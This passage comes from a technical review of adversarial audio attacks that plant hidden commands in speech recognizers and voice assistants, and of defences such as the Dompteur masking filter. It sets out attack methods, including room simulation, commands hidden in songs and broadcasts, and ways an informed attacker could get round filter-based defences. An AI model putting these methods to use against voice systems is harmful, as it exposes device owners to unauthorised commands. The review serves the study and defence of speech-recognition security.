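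*Imperio* also compares a generic attack, which draws from a very wide range of rooms, with one adapted to the playback room. Neither was consistently ahead in exact successes, but the generic attack had the lower WER. This is plausible because variety keeps gradient descent from exploiting the peculiarities of a few rooms. In a simulation by Ettenhofer and colleagues, using a new room every round produced the exact target text 86% of the time, compared with 46% to 48% for a fixed pool of 128 rooms and 14% to 18% for a pool of 32. But in their tests in a real office, adapting the reverberation time helped, contrary to the result in *Imperio*. The two groups used different recognizers, rooms and loudspeakers, so it is unclear how much an attacker gains from knowing the room.

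### Is one working example enough?

Schönherr and colleagues respond to the high error rates by arguing that an attacker needs only one working recording. The attacker can compute many examples with the same command and keep the most robust. Their data give this some support, because examples that succeeded in simulation were more likely to succeed when played. An attacker can therefore sort them without entering the victim's home. In the office tests by Ettenhofer and colleagues, nearly all recordings failed, but 2 of 50 worked in all ten playbacks once the attack used a suitable reverberation time.

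The argument is strongest for broadcasts. A command hidden in a television advertisement reaches many homes at once, and would still do damage if it worked in only one living room in twenty. The argument is weaker for a burglar who wants to open a particular door, because the burglar can't know which recording will work in that room, and each failed attempt is another noisy clip that people may hear. Choosing the best of many examples in a lab also makes its success rate look higher than it will be elsewhere.

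Ruhr-Universität Bochum announced the results in October 2019, while the research was still under revision, in a press release titled *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands*. According to the release, the attacks once needed a data interface but now "work perfectly well over the air", and the generic attack works at least as well as the adapted one. The comparison is fair when measured by WER. But "perfectly well" is wrong for an attack that succeeded in at most 3.7% of cases in the first version of the paper, and in a quarter of examples under good conditions in the revision. "Inaudible" is even harder to defend, because it describes the masked examples, which hardly ever worked. The release itself compares the added sound to random static.

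### The price of robustness

*Imperio* measures the added noise, while Qin and colleagues asked listeners about it. They used 1,000 simulated rooms to make their examples and another 100 to test them. Their attack first finds a quiet perturbation that works in one random room, then raises the limit on its peak slightly and requires it to work in several random rooms. The last stage adds the masking penalty.

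The penalty uses the masking threshold of the dry (reverberation-free) recording, because computing a new threshold for every room would be slow. Qin and colleagues justify this by noting that a room multiplies the spectra of carrier and perturbation by the same factor. That reasoning holds when the noise and its masker share a frequency, but a room can weaken one more than the other when their frequencies differ, as in the earlier example of a loudspeaker that made noise at 1,166 Hz audible.

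The table compares the results with those of the quieter examples Qin and colleagues made for direct input. The success rates come from simulated rooms, and "judged different" is the share of comparisons in which listeners heard a difference from the original.

| Version | Exact target text | Listeners heard noise | Picked out the original | Judged different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, made for direct input | 0% | 23% | 66% | 24% |
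| Robust, no masking | 62.96% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Robust and masked | 49.65% | 83% | 89% | 71% |

The first row repeats the listening results given earlier, from a test in which 19% of answers reported noise in clean speech. Only 6% of answers did so in the test of robust examples, probably because the clean recordings sounded cleaner next to very noisy ones, but this difference doesn't change the comparison much. Masking made the robust examples less noticeable, and listeners thought the masked version less distorted 91% of the time, but most people could still hear the noise.

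The success rate of about 50% may also be somewhat too high. In 19% of cases, adding the masking penalty removed all robustness. If the 49.65% covers only the remaining examples, as the wording suggests, the rate for all 100 would be about 40%. Qin and colleagues state that their examples do not work when played through a real loudspeaker, although their room simulator is quite realistic.

Ettenhofer and colleagues tested a similar attack outside simulation, against an end-to-end recognizer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, using four target sentences and 50 recordings. In each round, they convolved the recording with each of eight new impulse responses from FAST-RIR, a neural network that can generate them quickly. Their masking model treats tonal and noise-like maskers separately, unlike Qin and colleagues' simpler one.

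In simulated rooms, the average WER was 36.54% for the robust attack and 26.44% for the version that also used masking. Masking seems to have helped here, in contrast to the Bochum results, probably because it loosened the limit on the perturbation. The plain robust attack limited the perturbation's energy, while the masked one limited only the part above the masking threshold, so its perturbation could be much stronger. The average SNR was 3.6 dB for the masked attack and 15.64 dB for the plain one. In the Bochum attack, masking added a limit to a perturbation that had none before.

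The attack almost entirely failed in a real office. Even with the loudspeaker 50 cm from the microphone, the WER was 94.80% for the robust version and 97.40% for the masked one. Neither produced the exact target text, though single words from it often appeared in the transcripts. At 3 metres, the robust version had a WER of 99.04%. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that the simulation lacked the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' measurements in the anechoic chamber.

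They then adjusted the simulated reverberation time by trial and error for the shortest sentence, "please open the door", using the version without masking. Narrowing the range from 0.4–0.8 seconds to 0.4–0.5 seconds lowered the WER from 95.03% to 74.82%, and 8.4% of playbacks produced the exact text. An attacker would need access to the room or a good copy of it to tune the attack this way.

Twenty-five listeners, mostly young and mostly in quiet places, rated the original recordings as clean 82% of the time. They rated attacked recordings as clean 36% of the time with masking alone, 6% with masking and room simulation, and 2% with room simulation alone. Nobody judged the recordings with both masking and room simulation identical to the originals, compared with 44% for masking alone. The masked recordings that worked in simulated rooms were thus easy to notice, and they still failed in the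 office.

### Short distances and short phrases

Studies with higher success rates used easier or quite different tests. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) attacked DeepSpeech using 615 impulse responses recorded in real rooms. They added random noise to imitate the background and the equipment. They did not use a hearing model, but kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where their devices distorted sound least.

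Yakura and Sakuma hid each of three short phrases, such as "open the door", in two four-second music clips and played the results in a meeting room at a distance of half a metre. All six combinations worked in ten playbacks out of ten, and also when a transmitter broadcast them to a nearby FM radio. The signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) ranged from 0.2 to 13.4 dB. At 0.2 dB, the perturbation has about the same power as the music. They also found six versions with quieter perturbations, at SNRs from 4.2 to 14.6 dB, that worked at least half the time.

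The 100% success rate depends on heavy selection. For each combination of music and phrase, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that always worked. This assumes that the attacker needs only one working example and can test in the room where it will be played. The result shows that such a recording can exist for a given room and set of devices, but not how well it would work in another room.

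Using impulse responses mainly made the perturbation quieter. Without them, the other two techniques still produced a working version of "hello world", but its SNR was about −4 dB, so the perturbation had more than twice the power of the music. No version worked without the frequency limit.

Of the 25 people who listened to each recording, 32% to 56% noticed something abnormal. They typically compared the sound to a bad phone connection or a highly compressed file. Nobody wrote down the phrase, but when listeners chose from a list of eight phrases, one or two of the 25 picked the right one for most recordings. The test therefore supports the claim that the command is hard to understand, but not the claim that the recordings sound normal.

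Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, combined a hearing model with simulated rooms and real playback. Their penalty multiplies the perturbation's energy at each frequency by 10^(−βθ), where θ is the masking threshold in decibels and β is 0.06. Noise where the threshold is 10 dB lower is therefore penalized about four times as heavily. DeepSpeech transcribed all 100 attacked recordings as "open the door" when they were fed to it directly. Using the hearing model added more noise, lowering the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but raised PESQ, a computed speech quality score with a maximum of 4.5, from 3.3 to 4.0. They ran no listening test.

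Szurley and Kolter played their recordings in an anechoic chamber, which has almost no reflections to interfere with the attack. With the carrier and the perturbation coming from two loudspeakers 10 cm apart, and the microphone 15 cm away, three of four trials had no errors when the recognizer used a language model. The average WER over the four trials was 0.5, which is too low to be a percentage for a short phrase. If it is a ratio, the fourth trial had a WER of 200%, and the attack mostly failed with a single loudspeaker at moderate volume, where they report averages of 3 and 4.

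Chen and colleagues got the strongest results at a distance. They collected 370 impulse responses from four public databases and minimized the average loss over all of them. The attack worked at less than a metre, but at 2 metres far fewer commands were transcribed in full, though about 90% of the characters were still correct.

They then trained a second network to predict, from the recording's features, which of 21 environments an impulse response came from. The attack rewards perturbations that make this prediction wrong, so that they lose traces of particular rooms and devices. A further term penalizes perturbations whose transcription changes when a little noise is added. With both additions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time at up to 6 metres in an office building, and 85.5% of the time on average in most positions without a line of sight. The team played each example 100 times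 at 29 locations and recorded it on four phone models. A six-second example took five to seven hours to compute on one graphics processor.

Chen and colleagues shaped the noise to resemble a sound that people might expect, such as music or birdsong, rather than using a masking threshold. They also removed the noise where it contributed little. This version worked at up to 3 metres instead of 6. Their project page gives computed distortion scores for several attacks, where lower is better. The 3-metre version scores 21.1 and the 6-metre version 25.2, practically the same as the 25.1 for Yakura and Sakuma's attack at half a metre.

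*Metamorph* also reports that up to 99.5% of answers from 50 listeners found no change in the words, but this is little evidence of whether people heard added noise. Each perturbation fits only one carrier, and the room has to be fairly quiet. Even so, the 90% success rate at 6 metres is far above the Bochum rates. This may be because DeepSpeech is easier to attack than Kaldi, because the loudspeaker was of high quality, or because the attack didn't have to stay near a masking threshold. No test on the same recognizer separates these explanations.

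Spoiling a transcript is easier than planting a chosen command. In a 2026 test of the attack from *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which rebuilds speech with a vocoder, smartphones recorded the altered speech from a loudspeaker in one indoor room. The word error rate against the true transcript was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way. This attack does not plant chosen text, and the test covered no other rooms, distances or noise levels.

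### A 2026 test on wav2vec 2.0

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) again combines room simulation with masking, this time for a planted text. In it, Alexey Protopopov simulated more than 700 rooms, each with a sofa and a curtained wall, and summed the losses from all of them in every round. The attack also filters the sound to imitate the loudspeaker and microphone, and adds random silence at both ends. Protopopov played the results through a small portable speaker and recorded them with a laptop's built-in microphone.

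The masking penalty starts at a weight of zero, and the attack raises the weight by a fixed amount each time the recognizer outputs the target text in every simulated room. Protopopov expected the penalty to make the attack weaker, but the opposite happened:

| Parts of the simulation | Success with no masking penalty | Success at weight 0.15 | Hours to compute, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
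| All | 0% | 40% | 1.0 and 11.5 |
| No loudspeaker and microphone filter | 0% | 20% | 1.4 and 8.2 |
| No rooms | 0% | 0% | 0.3 and 1.1 |
| No random silence | 0% | 10% | 0.5 and 5.0 |

Each percentage comes from one recording played ten times, so 40% means four successful playbacks. With the full simulation, the WER also fell from 44% to 9%.

The hearing model may have contributed little to this improvement. The attack without the penalty stopped as soon as it had worked once in all the simulated rooms. The masked version had to keep working in all of them while the penalty grew, and it had more than eleven times as long to do so. The longer optimization alone could have made it more robust. A fair test would give both versions the same number of rounds and use more than one recording.

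The masked recording was less noticeable, but it still sounded noisy. Protopopov had planned to raise the weight to 1, but the number of rounds needed grew roughly exponentially with the weight. He gave up when 10,000 rounds had taken more than two days.

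## Training a recognizer to ignore inaudible sound

Commands that survive playback in a room are usually loud enough to notice, but a file sent straight to the recognizer can carry a much quieter perturbation. Eisenhofer and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind the 2018 attack, wanted to make attacks through files audible too. They presented their defence, Dompteur (French for "tamer"), at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021. It is a version of Kaldi that deletes the sound people can't hear before the neural network receives it. An attacker can still plant a command, but only by changing parts of the recording that a listener can hear.

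The aim is modest because researchers had repeatedly broken defences meant to rule out adversarial examples, typically by designing an attack for the specific defence. It is also impossible to rule them out if the attacker may change the recording without limit, because the attacker could replace it with a recording of somebody speaking the command. The recognizer could not reject that recording without also rejecting commands from its owner.

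Ordinary speech recognizers are vulnerable to hidden noise because training rewards any pattern that helps predict the right words, whether or not people can hear it. Kaldi processes frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, but the human voice lies mostly between 300 and 5,000 Hz, and even in that range louder sounds mask many components. Eisenhofer and colleagues reasoned that a network trained without these inaudible parts would not rely on them, so changing them would not help an attacker.

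### Two filters and a retrained network

The first filter compares every point of the spectrum with the masking threshold for that frame and frequency:

M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

T(n, k) = S(n, k) · M(n, k)

Here n is the frame, k the frequency step, S the recording's spectrum, H the threshold from the MPEG-1 hearing model and T the filtered spectrum. The filter adds the margin Φ, in decibels, to the threshold before the comparison. At Φ = 0, it deletes the sound that the model predicts is inaudible. A negative margin keeps some of that sound, and a positive one also deletes sound that people can hear. For example, the earlier 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz gives a threshold of 32 dB at 1,166 Hz. A 40 dB component there is audible, and the filter keeps it at Φ = 0 but deletes it at Φ = 12, where the limit is 44 dB.

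Under the same formula, the threshold at the tone's frequency is only 8.4 dB below the tone, so a margin of 12 dB would delete the tone. Dompteur still transcribes most speech correctly at that margin, so its thresholds evidently lie further below the loud parts of speech.

The second filter is a band-pass that sets T(n, k) to zero for frequencies below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz. The published formula has the two cut-offs swapped, so as written it would remove the speech and keep the rest. This must be a misprint, since the recognizer works.

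Other researchers had already used compression and similar filters to clean recordings before passing them to an unchanged recognizer. Eisenhofer and colleagues instead trained Kaldi from scratch on filtered speech, using the standard Wall Street Journal recipe. The network learns to recognize words from the sound left after filtering and gets the same kind of input in use as in training. The filters add little computing time, but adopting the defence requires retraining the recognizer.

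### The cost on ordinary speech

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested each version on 333 sentences with a combined length of about 42 minutes. They trained three models per setting and reported the best. These are the WERs against the true transcripts, so here a low number is good for the defender:

| Filter margin Φ | Without band-pass | With band-pass, 200–7,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| No masking filter | 5.90% | 5.55% |
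| −3 dB | 6.06% | 5.83% |
| 0 dB | 6.50% | 6.10% |
| 3 dB | 6.68% | 6.13% |
| 6 dB | 6.72% | 6.45% |
| 9 dB | 6.75% | 6.68% |
| 12 dB | 7.62% | 7.37% |
| 13 dB | 7.76% | 7.74% |
| 14 dB | 8.05% | 7.83% |

The band-pass filter alone improved on plain Kaldi, and Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that it might help speech recognizers in general. The evidence for this is weak. They chose the best of 36 cut-off combinations on the test set itself, and the result for each combination was already the best of three models. The test set's 42 minutes of read speech probably hold between 5,000 and 6,000 words, so the gain of 0.35 percentage points is about 20 words. Choosing the best of so many results could produce a gain that small by luck.

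The masking filter reduces accuracy at every margin. At Φ = 0, with the band-pass, the WER is only 0.2 points above plain Kaldi's. At Φ = 14, it is 7.83%, about a third higher than plain Kaldi's. These results are for clean, read speech, so the loss on noisy or casual speech is unknown.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also swapped the inputs, to find out whether the retrained network had really stopped using inaudible sound. They gave plain Kaldi speech that had passed through the masking filter at Φ = 0, and gave the retrained versions ordinary speech with the masking filter switched off:

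| Recognizer | Ordinary speech | Filtered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Retrained, masking filter only | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Retrained, both filters | 6.33% | 6.10% |

Plain Kaldi gets much worse on filtered speech, although a person should hear hardly any difference. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Kaldi relies heavily on inaudible sound, while Dompteur has learned to ignore it. The claim about Dompteur fits the numbers, since the retrained versions change by only 0.2 to 0.3 points either way.

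The first half has another possible explanation. The filter leaves gaps in the spectrum that were absent from plain Kaldi's training data, and a network can make errors on unfamiliar input even if the missing parts carried no information about the words. A minor problem is that the version with only the masking filter did better, by perhaps 15 words, when the deleted sound was restored. If that difference is real, the inaudible parts carry a little useful information about speech.

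### An attacker who knows the filters

The 2018 attack, used as it stood and with its hearing thresholds on, never succeeded against Dompteur. That is a weak test, because the filter removes precisely the sound that this attack tries to use. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore built an adaptive attack. The attacker knows the whole system, filters included, and may add as much noise as needed. The filters become part of the computation through which the attack sends its gradient, which passes only through the points that the filters keep:

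∇S(n, k) = ∇T(n, k) · M(n, k)

The rest follows the test on plain Kaldi described earlier, with the same 50 speech clips and four step sizes. The team chose clips and a target that were easy to attack. Every version of Dompteur used the band-pass. For each clip, the table counts the least noisy success among the four step sizes:

| Recognizer | Successes | Average SNRseg | Least noisy example |
|---|---|---|---|
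| Plain Kaldi, attack without thresholds | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB | 14.44 dB |
| Plain Kaldi, attack with thresholds | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB | 18.50 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB | 10.63 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB | 8.31 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB | 5.53 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB | 3.23 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB | −13.56 dB |
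| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 of 50 | −13.71 dB | −11.73 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – | – |

A negative SNRseg means the perturbation is stronger than the speech in the average frame. At Φ = 12, the average of −15.62 dB corresponds to a perturbation with about 36 times the energy of the speech, which is clearly audible.

At Φ = 0, where the filter deletes only what the model predicts to be inaudible, every attack succeeded. The perturbation was only 2.4 dB stronger than in the attack on plain Kaldi without thresholds. So deleting inaudible sound does little by itself, possibly because the thresholds are too low for this purpose or because the network also responds to small changes in audible sound. The protection comes from deleting audible sound as well.

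The introduction to the Dompteur paper claims an average of 24.33 dB of added perturbation "while remaining accurate for benign inputs". This is the difference between 8.71 dB for plain Kaldi and −15.62 dB at Φ = 12, so it compares 37 successful attacks with two. At that margin, the WER on ordinary speech is 7.37%, compared with 6.10% at Φ = 0. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off later in the paper. They recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against an attacker with full knowledge, and report that this raises the WER by 1.82 points or more from the 5.55% measured with the band-pass filter alone.

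An attacker may need only one good recording, so the least noisy example matters more than the average. At Φ = 6 the least noisy example had an SNRseg of 5.53 dB, nearly the average for the plain attack on unprotected Kaldi. At Φ = 9 it was 3.23 dB. The success rate drops sharply between 9 and 12 dB, leaving too few successes above that point to tell how noisy a typical example would be. Zero successes out of 50 at Φ = 14 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and Eisenhofer and colleagues warn that other clips might work.

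Longer commands require the attacker to add more noise. In a separate test with 400 attacks at Φ = 0, the SNRseg fell as the number of speech sounds embedded in each second of the carrier rose, then levelled off at about 12 sounds per second.

### Music, birdsong and the band-pass alone

An attacker can choose a carrier other than speech. The team repeated the attack on 50 clips each of birdsong and music, again keeping the least noisy success for each clip:

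| Recognizer | Birdsong, successes | Birdsong, SNRseg | Music, successes | Music, SNRseg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Kaldi, attack without thresholds | 50 of 50 | 11.83 dB | 45 of 50 | 23.26 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 9.58 dB | 50 of 50 | 26.35 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 31 of 50 | −2.15 dB | 45 of 50 | 16.03 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 5 of 50 | −12.25 dB | 3 of 50 | 1.94 dB |

At Φ = 0, the defence made music easier to attack. More attacks succeeded than on plain Kaldi, and with about 3 dB less noise. The filter may delete quiet parts of the music that the attacker would otherwise have to override. For birdsong, the noise rose by only 2.25 dB. At Φ = 12, few attacks succeeded with music or birdsong, as with speech.

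The three successes with music at Φ = 12 had an average SNRseg of 1.94 dB, so the perturbation had about two thirds of the power of the music. Eisenhofer and colleagues explain that music gets higher values because its loudness varies more, and that the absolute amount of noise is similar in the other carriers. Still, 1.94 dB is close to the noise level in the playback versions of *CommanderSong*, though the two studies measured noise differently. Many listeners blamed the noise in those versions on the loudspeaker or the radio.

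The band-pass filter does little against an informed attacker, who moves the noise into the remaining band. With the masking filter off, the team attacked 20 speech clips for up to 1,000 rounds at six combinations of cut-offs. The attack succeeded on 17 to 20 clips when the band reached up to 5,000 or 7,000 Hz. Successes fell to 11 or 12 only when the upper limit was 3,000 Hz, and these versions had WERs of 6.40% and 7.09% on ordinary speech. The SNRseg stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB for all six combinations.

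A low-pass filter looks far more effective when the attacker does not account for it. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, retrained a small hybrid recognizer for spoken digits on speech without the frequencies above about 7,000 Hz. Its WER on clean speech stayed at 0.80%, while the WER against the attacker's target text rose from 10% to 44%. Adding a step that keeps only the slowly changing part of the signal raised the WER against the target text to 94%, but nearly tripled the errors on clean speech. These attacks did not account for the filters, and Pizarro and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Dompteur's results suggest that much of the gain from the low-pass filter would disappear under such attacks.

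### What 355 listeners rated

Since SNRseg is only a rough guide to what people hear, Eisenhofer and colleagues also ran a MUSHRA test, like the one in the 2018 study. They recruited 355 people, with an average age of about 42, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants had to use a computer and could choose headphones or loudspeakers.

Each person rated six sets of recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained an unlabelled copy of the original, an adversarial example made using hearing thresholds against plain Kaldi, three made against Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately bad version. The team made the bad version by mixing the noise from three adversarial examples into the original, at least 6 dB louder than in any of the examples in the set.

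The choice of recordings favoured the attacker. The team considered only carriers for which the attack had worked on all four recognizers, and chose the ones with the least noise at Φ = 12. If the two speech sets came from the 50 clips above, they must have been the only two successes at that margin.

Which version people heard explained about 77% of the variation in their ratings. This held for all three kinds of carrier and across age, gender and first language. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that the defence makes attacks "clearly noticeable" and easier to hear than those made for plain Kaldi.

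The conclusion is probably right, given how much noise the examples contain at Φ = 6 and 12, but the 77% is not strong evidence for it. The six versions include the clean original and a deliberately bad one, and the gap between those two would produce a large percentage even if the examples for Dompteur sounded no worse than those for Kaldi. The paper only plots the ratings of the individual versions and reports no separate test of one attack against the other. It is also unclear how well the result holds at Φ = 0, the setting with little loss of accuracy.

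The participants always had the original to compare with, as in the 2018 test. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not examine whether a recording would seem suspicious by itself or whether listeners could make out the command. They describe the ideal defence as one that forces an attacker to change the audio so much that a listener hears the target text. With Dompteur, which they regard as a first step towards this, listeners still hear noise.

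### Would a better attack do better?

The adaptive attack computes its gradient with the filter's mask M held fixed. This is nearly correct mathematically, because M jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero except at the jump. But an attacker can't tell from a zero derivative that the jump exists.

Suppose the limit at some point of the spectrum is 44 dB and the carrier reaches 38 dB there, so the filter deletes it. Raising the level at that point by 5 dB has no effect, but raising it by 7 dB makes the sound reappear at 45 dB, where it could help to spell out the command. The gradient at that point is zero, so gradient descent leaves the level unchanged.

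The thresholds depend on the whole recording, including the perturbation, so a strong added sound raises them at neighbouring frequencies and can make the filter delete parts of the original speech. An attacker could use this to remove the original words. A gradient computed with a fixed mask also misses this effect.

In the code that Eisenhofer and colleagues published, the attack recomputes the thresholds, and with them the mask, after a set number of rounds. Changes at neighbouring points can also spill into a deleted point, as in the 2018 attack. Deleted points can therefore come back, but mostly by accident.

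The results for the four step sizes are consistent with this. At Φ = 9, step sizes of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 gave 4, 10, 20 and 23 successes. Large steps are more likely to push a deleted point over the limit, but they also add more noise, and Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute the pattern to small steps getting stuck in poor solutions. Either way, success depended heavily on how well the optimization worked, so the attack may have failed on recordings for which a working perturbation exists. They note that the error rate had levelled off within 2,000 rounds, but this shows only that more rounds of the same method would not have helped.

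A standard remedy for the mask's lack of a useful gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker applies the real filter when computing the recognizer's output, but replaces the mask with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. One option is a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the limit, so that a point 6 dB below it gets a small gradient instead of none. *MUTE* (2026), a paper on protecting voice recordings from misuse in generated talking-head videos, uses BPDA to get a gradient through a similar mask, which its simulated attacker uses to remove protective noise by keeping or deleting points of the spectrum.

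The noise levels may also overstate how much noise an attacker needs. Eisenhofer and colleagues picked the least noisy of four results, but they do not seem to have tried to make the perturbation quieter once it worked. Qin and colleagues did this against Lingvo, with a second stage of 4,000 rounds. At Φ = 0 and 3, where every attack succeeded, a similar stage could probably remove some of the noise. It could also shape the rest to lie just above the filter's limit, where the network still receives it but people are least likely to notice it.

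No outside group seems to have published a test of Dompteur against a stronger attack, although its code and trained models have been public since 2021. The success counts at Φ = 12 and above therefore show only what one reasonable attack achieved.

### Masking filters in other recognizers

Eisenhofer and colleagues say their method suits any speech recognizer but tested it only on Kaldi, and nobody appears to have tried Dompteur itself on another system. The closest test is in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024), which does not cite Dompteur. Shah and Raj trained an end-to-end Conformer recognizer on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, computing its input in various ways. One of these deletes every point of the spectrum below the masking threshold, using a simplified version of Qin and colleagues' formula, without a margin or a band-pass filter.

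They then ran Qin and colleagues' attack, which uses the same hearing model, on ten recordings. The "log-mel" input in the table is the usual choice and pools the spectrum into 80 bands. The last row is their own design, which imitates how activity at one frequency in the ear suppresses the response to neighbouring frequencies.

| Input to the recognizer | WER, clean test set | WER, harder test set | SNR of the attack | WER against the target |
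|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 2.53% | 6.04% | 21.3 dB | 6.62% |
| Plain log spectrum | 2.30% | 5.82% | 15.0 dB | 3.68% |
| Spectrum with masked points deleted | 2.72% | 7.85% | 10.8 dB | 19.12% |
| Neighbour suppression | 2.50% | 6.17% | 8.6 dB | 0.00% |

Deleting masked points made the attack 10.5 dB noisier than with log-mel. But more than half of this gain came from using the full spectrum instead of 80 bands. Compared with the plain log spectrum, which is a fairer baseline, the gain was 4.2 dB. That is a little more than the 2.4 dB for Dompteur at Φ = 0, though ten recordings are too few to conclude much from the difference. Neighbour suppression, which doesn't compute a masking threshold, forced the attacker to add even more noise and barely reduced accuracy.

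The attack also produced its target text least often with the masked spectrum. Shah and Raj suspect that this was because jumps in the filter disturbed the gradient, the weakness discussed above. Against a simpler attack that only tries to cause errors, the masked spectrum did much worse than the plain one.

They also tested ordinary noise, which Eisenhofer and colleagues did not. On a benchmark with more than 100 kinds of noise and distortion, the WER rose by 26.75 points with masked points deleted and by 21.93 points with the plain log spectrum. If the same holds for Dompteur, it would lose more accuracy in a kitchen or a car than it did in the Wall Street Journal tests. The filter may do worse in noise because background noise raises the masking threshold, so it deletes quiet parts of speech that a recognizer could still have used.

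*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) defends models that answer speech with speech and can listen while talking. During a late stage of training, the method fills the inaudible range with noise shaped by the masking threshold, rather than removing the sound there, and penalizes the model for responding differently to the noisy and clean versions. The paper assumes an attacker who keeps the perturbation within a set number of decibels of the threshold. Dompteur sets no such limit and relies on people to notice any perturbation that gets through.

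### Does somebody have to be listening?

Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that an attack is much less harmful once people can hear it. This argument assumes that someone is within earshot, finds the noise odd, connects it with the voice assistant and can still undo the command.

Dompteur makes hidden commands noisy, which is a sensible defense when someone might hear them. It gives no protection when nobody is in the room or when a recognizer transcribes a file that nobody plays, but in those cases an attacker doesn't need an adversarial example and can use plain speech.

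An attack is harder to defend against when listeners hear the noise but don't find it suspicious. Ruhr University Bochum's *IT Security* (2019) describes, for example, a malicious attack in which a manipulated song on the radio orders a product or takes over a home automation system. Listeners could hear the noise and take it for ordinary radio hiss.

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that an attack needs only to be plausible, meaning that a listener who knows what to look for would believe the recording came from a harmless source, such as a bad phone line. They tested this on attacks against speaker identification systems, using answers from 119 online listeners. The listeners first heard six labelled examples, four of them attacked, and then rated 30 more recordings as normal,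 abnormal or unsure.

Listeners judged one standard attack to be normal about half the time, even with a perturbation limit a hundred times higher than an attacker would normally use. That was 5 percentage points more often than for genuine recordings with a lot of background noise, but less often than for randomly chosen genuine recordings, so the added noise did make the attack more noticeable.

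In the same test, listeners judged commands hidden in songs abnormal in 94% of their answers. They were judging samples for a voice identification system, where a song is out of place. A song might be the better disguise in a living room or a car, where music is normal. Travers and colleagues did not test speech recognizers. The speech examples for Dompteur at Φ = 12 would be much harder to pass off as bad recordings, because the noise drowns out the speaker. At Φ = 0 or 3, the noise is weaker than the speech on average, and a poor connection could explain it.

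The filter also estimates audibility at the microphone, while the person who is meant to notice an attack may be several metres away. If the attacker's loudspeaker is right next to the device, a quiet sound can exceed every threshold at the microphone and pass through the filter, yet be inaudible to that person over the noise of the room.

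## Defences that clean, detect or smooth the input

Dompteur requires retraining the recognizer on filtered speech. Most other defences change the recognizer less. They either clean each recording before recognition or reject recordings that show signs of an attack. Another group adds random noise so that a small perturbation can't determine the output. The published results depend heavily on whether the attacker in the test knew about the defence.

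### Compression and simple filters

The 2018 attack takes its hearing thresholds from MP3, so MP3 compression is an obvious way to remove the noise. Schönherr and colleagues briefly tried this on their own adversarial examples but give no error rates. Compression garbled the hidden command, but Kaldi did not recover the original sentence, perhaps because its training data contained no MP3 audio. They expected retraining on compressed speech to move the weakness into the audible part of the sound rather than remove it, which is roughly what Dompteur later did on purpose. *WaveGuard* (2021) reports more encouraging results for transformations of this kind. For some attacks, most of them recover the original text with few wrong characters.

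Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested three simple transformations. One halves the sampling rate to 8,000 per second and then restores it. Another rounds every sample to a multiple of 256, and the last replaces each sample with the median of its neighbours. They first applied these to 25 *CommanderSong* recordings, whose makers had not prepared for them. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech again, this time with the transformation built into the attack:

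| Transformation | Song commands that still worked | Errors on ordinary speech, relative to none | Success of the informed attack | Peak of the perturbation relative to the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 | – | −36.1 dB |
| Halved sampling rate | 8% | 3.9 | 92% | −21.4 dB |
| Rounding to 256 | 4% | 1.1 | 98% | −11.0 dB |
| Median of neighbours | 4% | 1.2 | 98% | −23.6 dB |

The last three columns are for LibriSpeech recordings. An attacker can easily get around rounding by restricting every change to a multiple of 256, which rounding leaves intact.

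The extra noise seems large enough to matter to listeners, although Yang and colleagues consider it too small. In their measurements, rounding raises the perturbation's peak from about a sixtieth of the carrier's to more than a quarter. Listeners often heard the perturbations in Carlini and Wagner's examples at much lower levels. These transformations therefore make an informed attack noisier but hardly ever stop it.

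### Cleaning with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into speech by removing a little noise at a time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used one as a cleaner, called AudioPure. It first adds random noise r to the recording:

x_noisy = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · r

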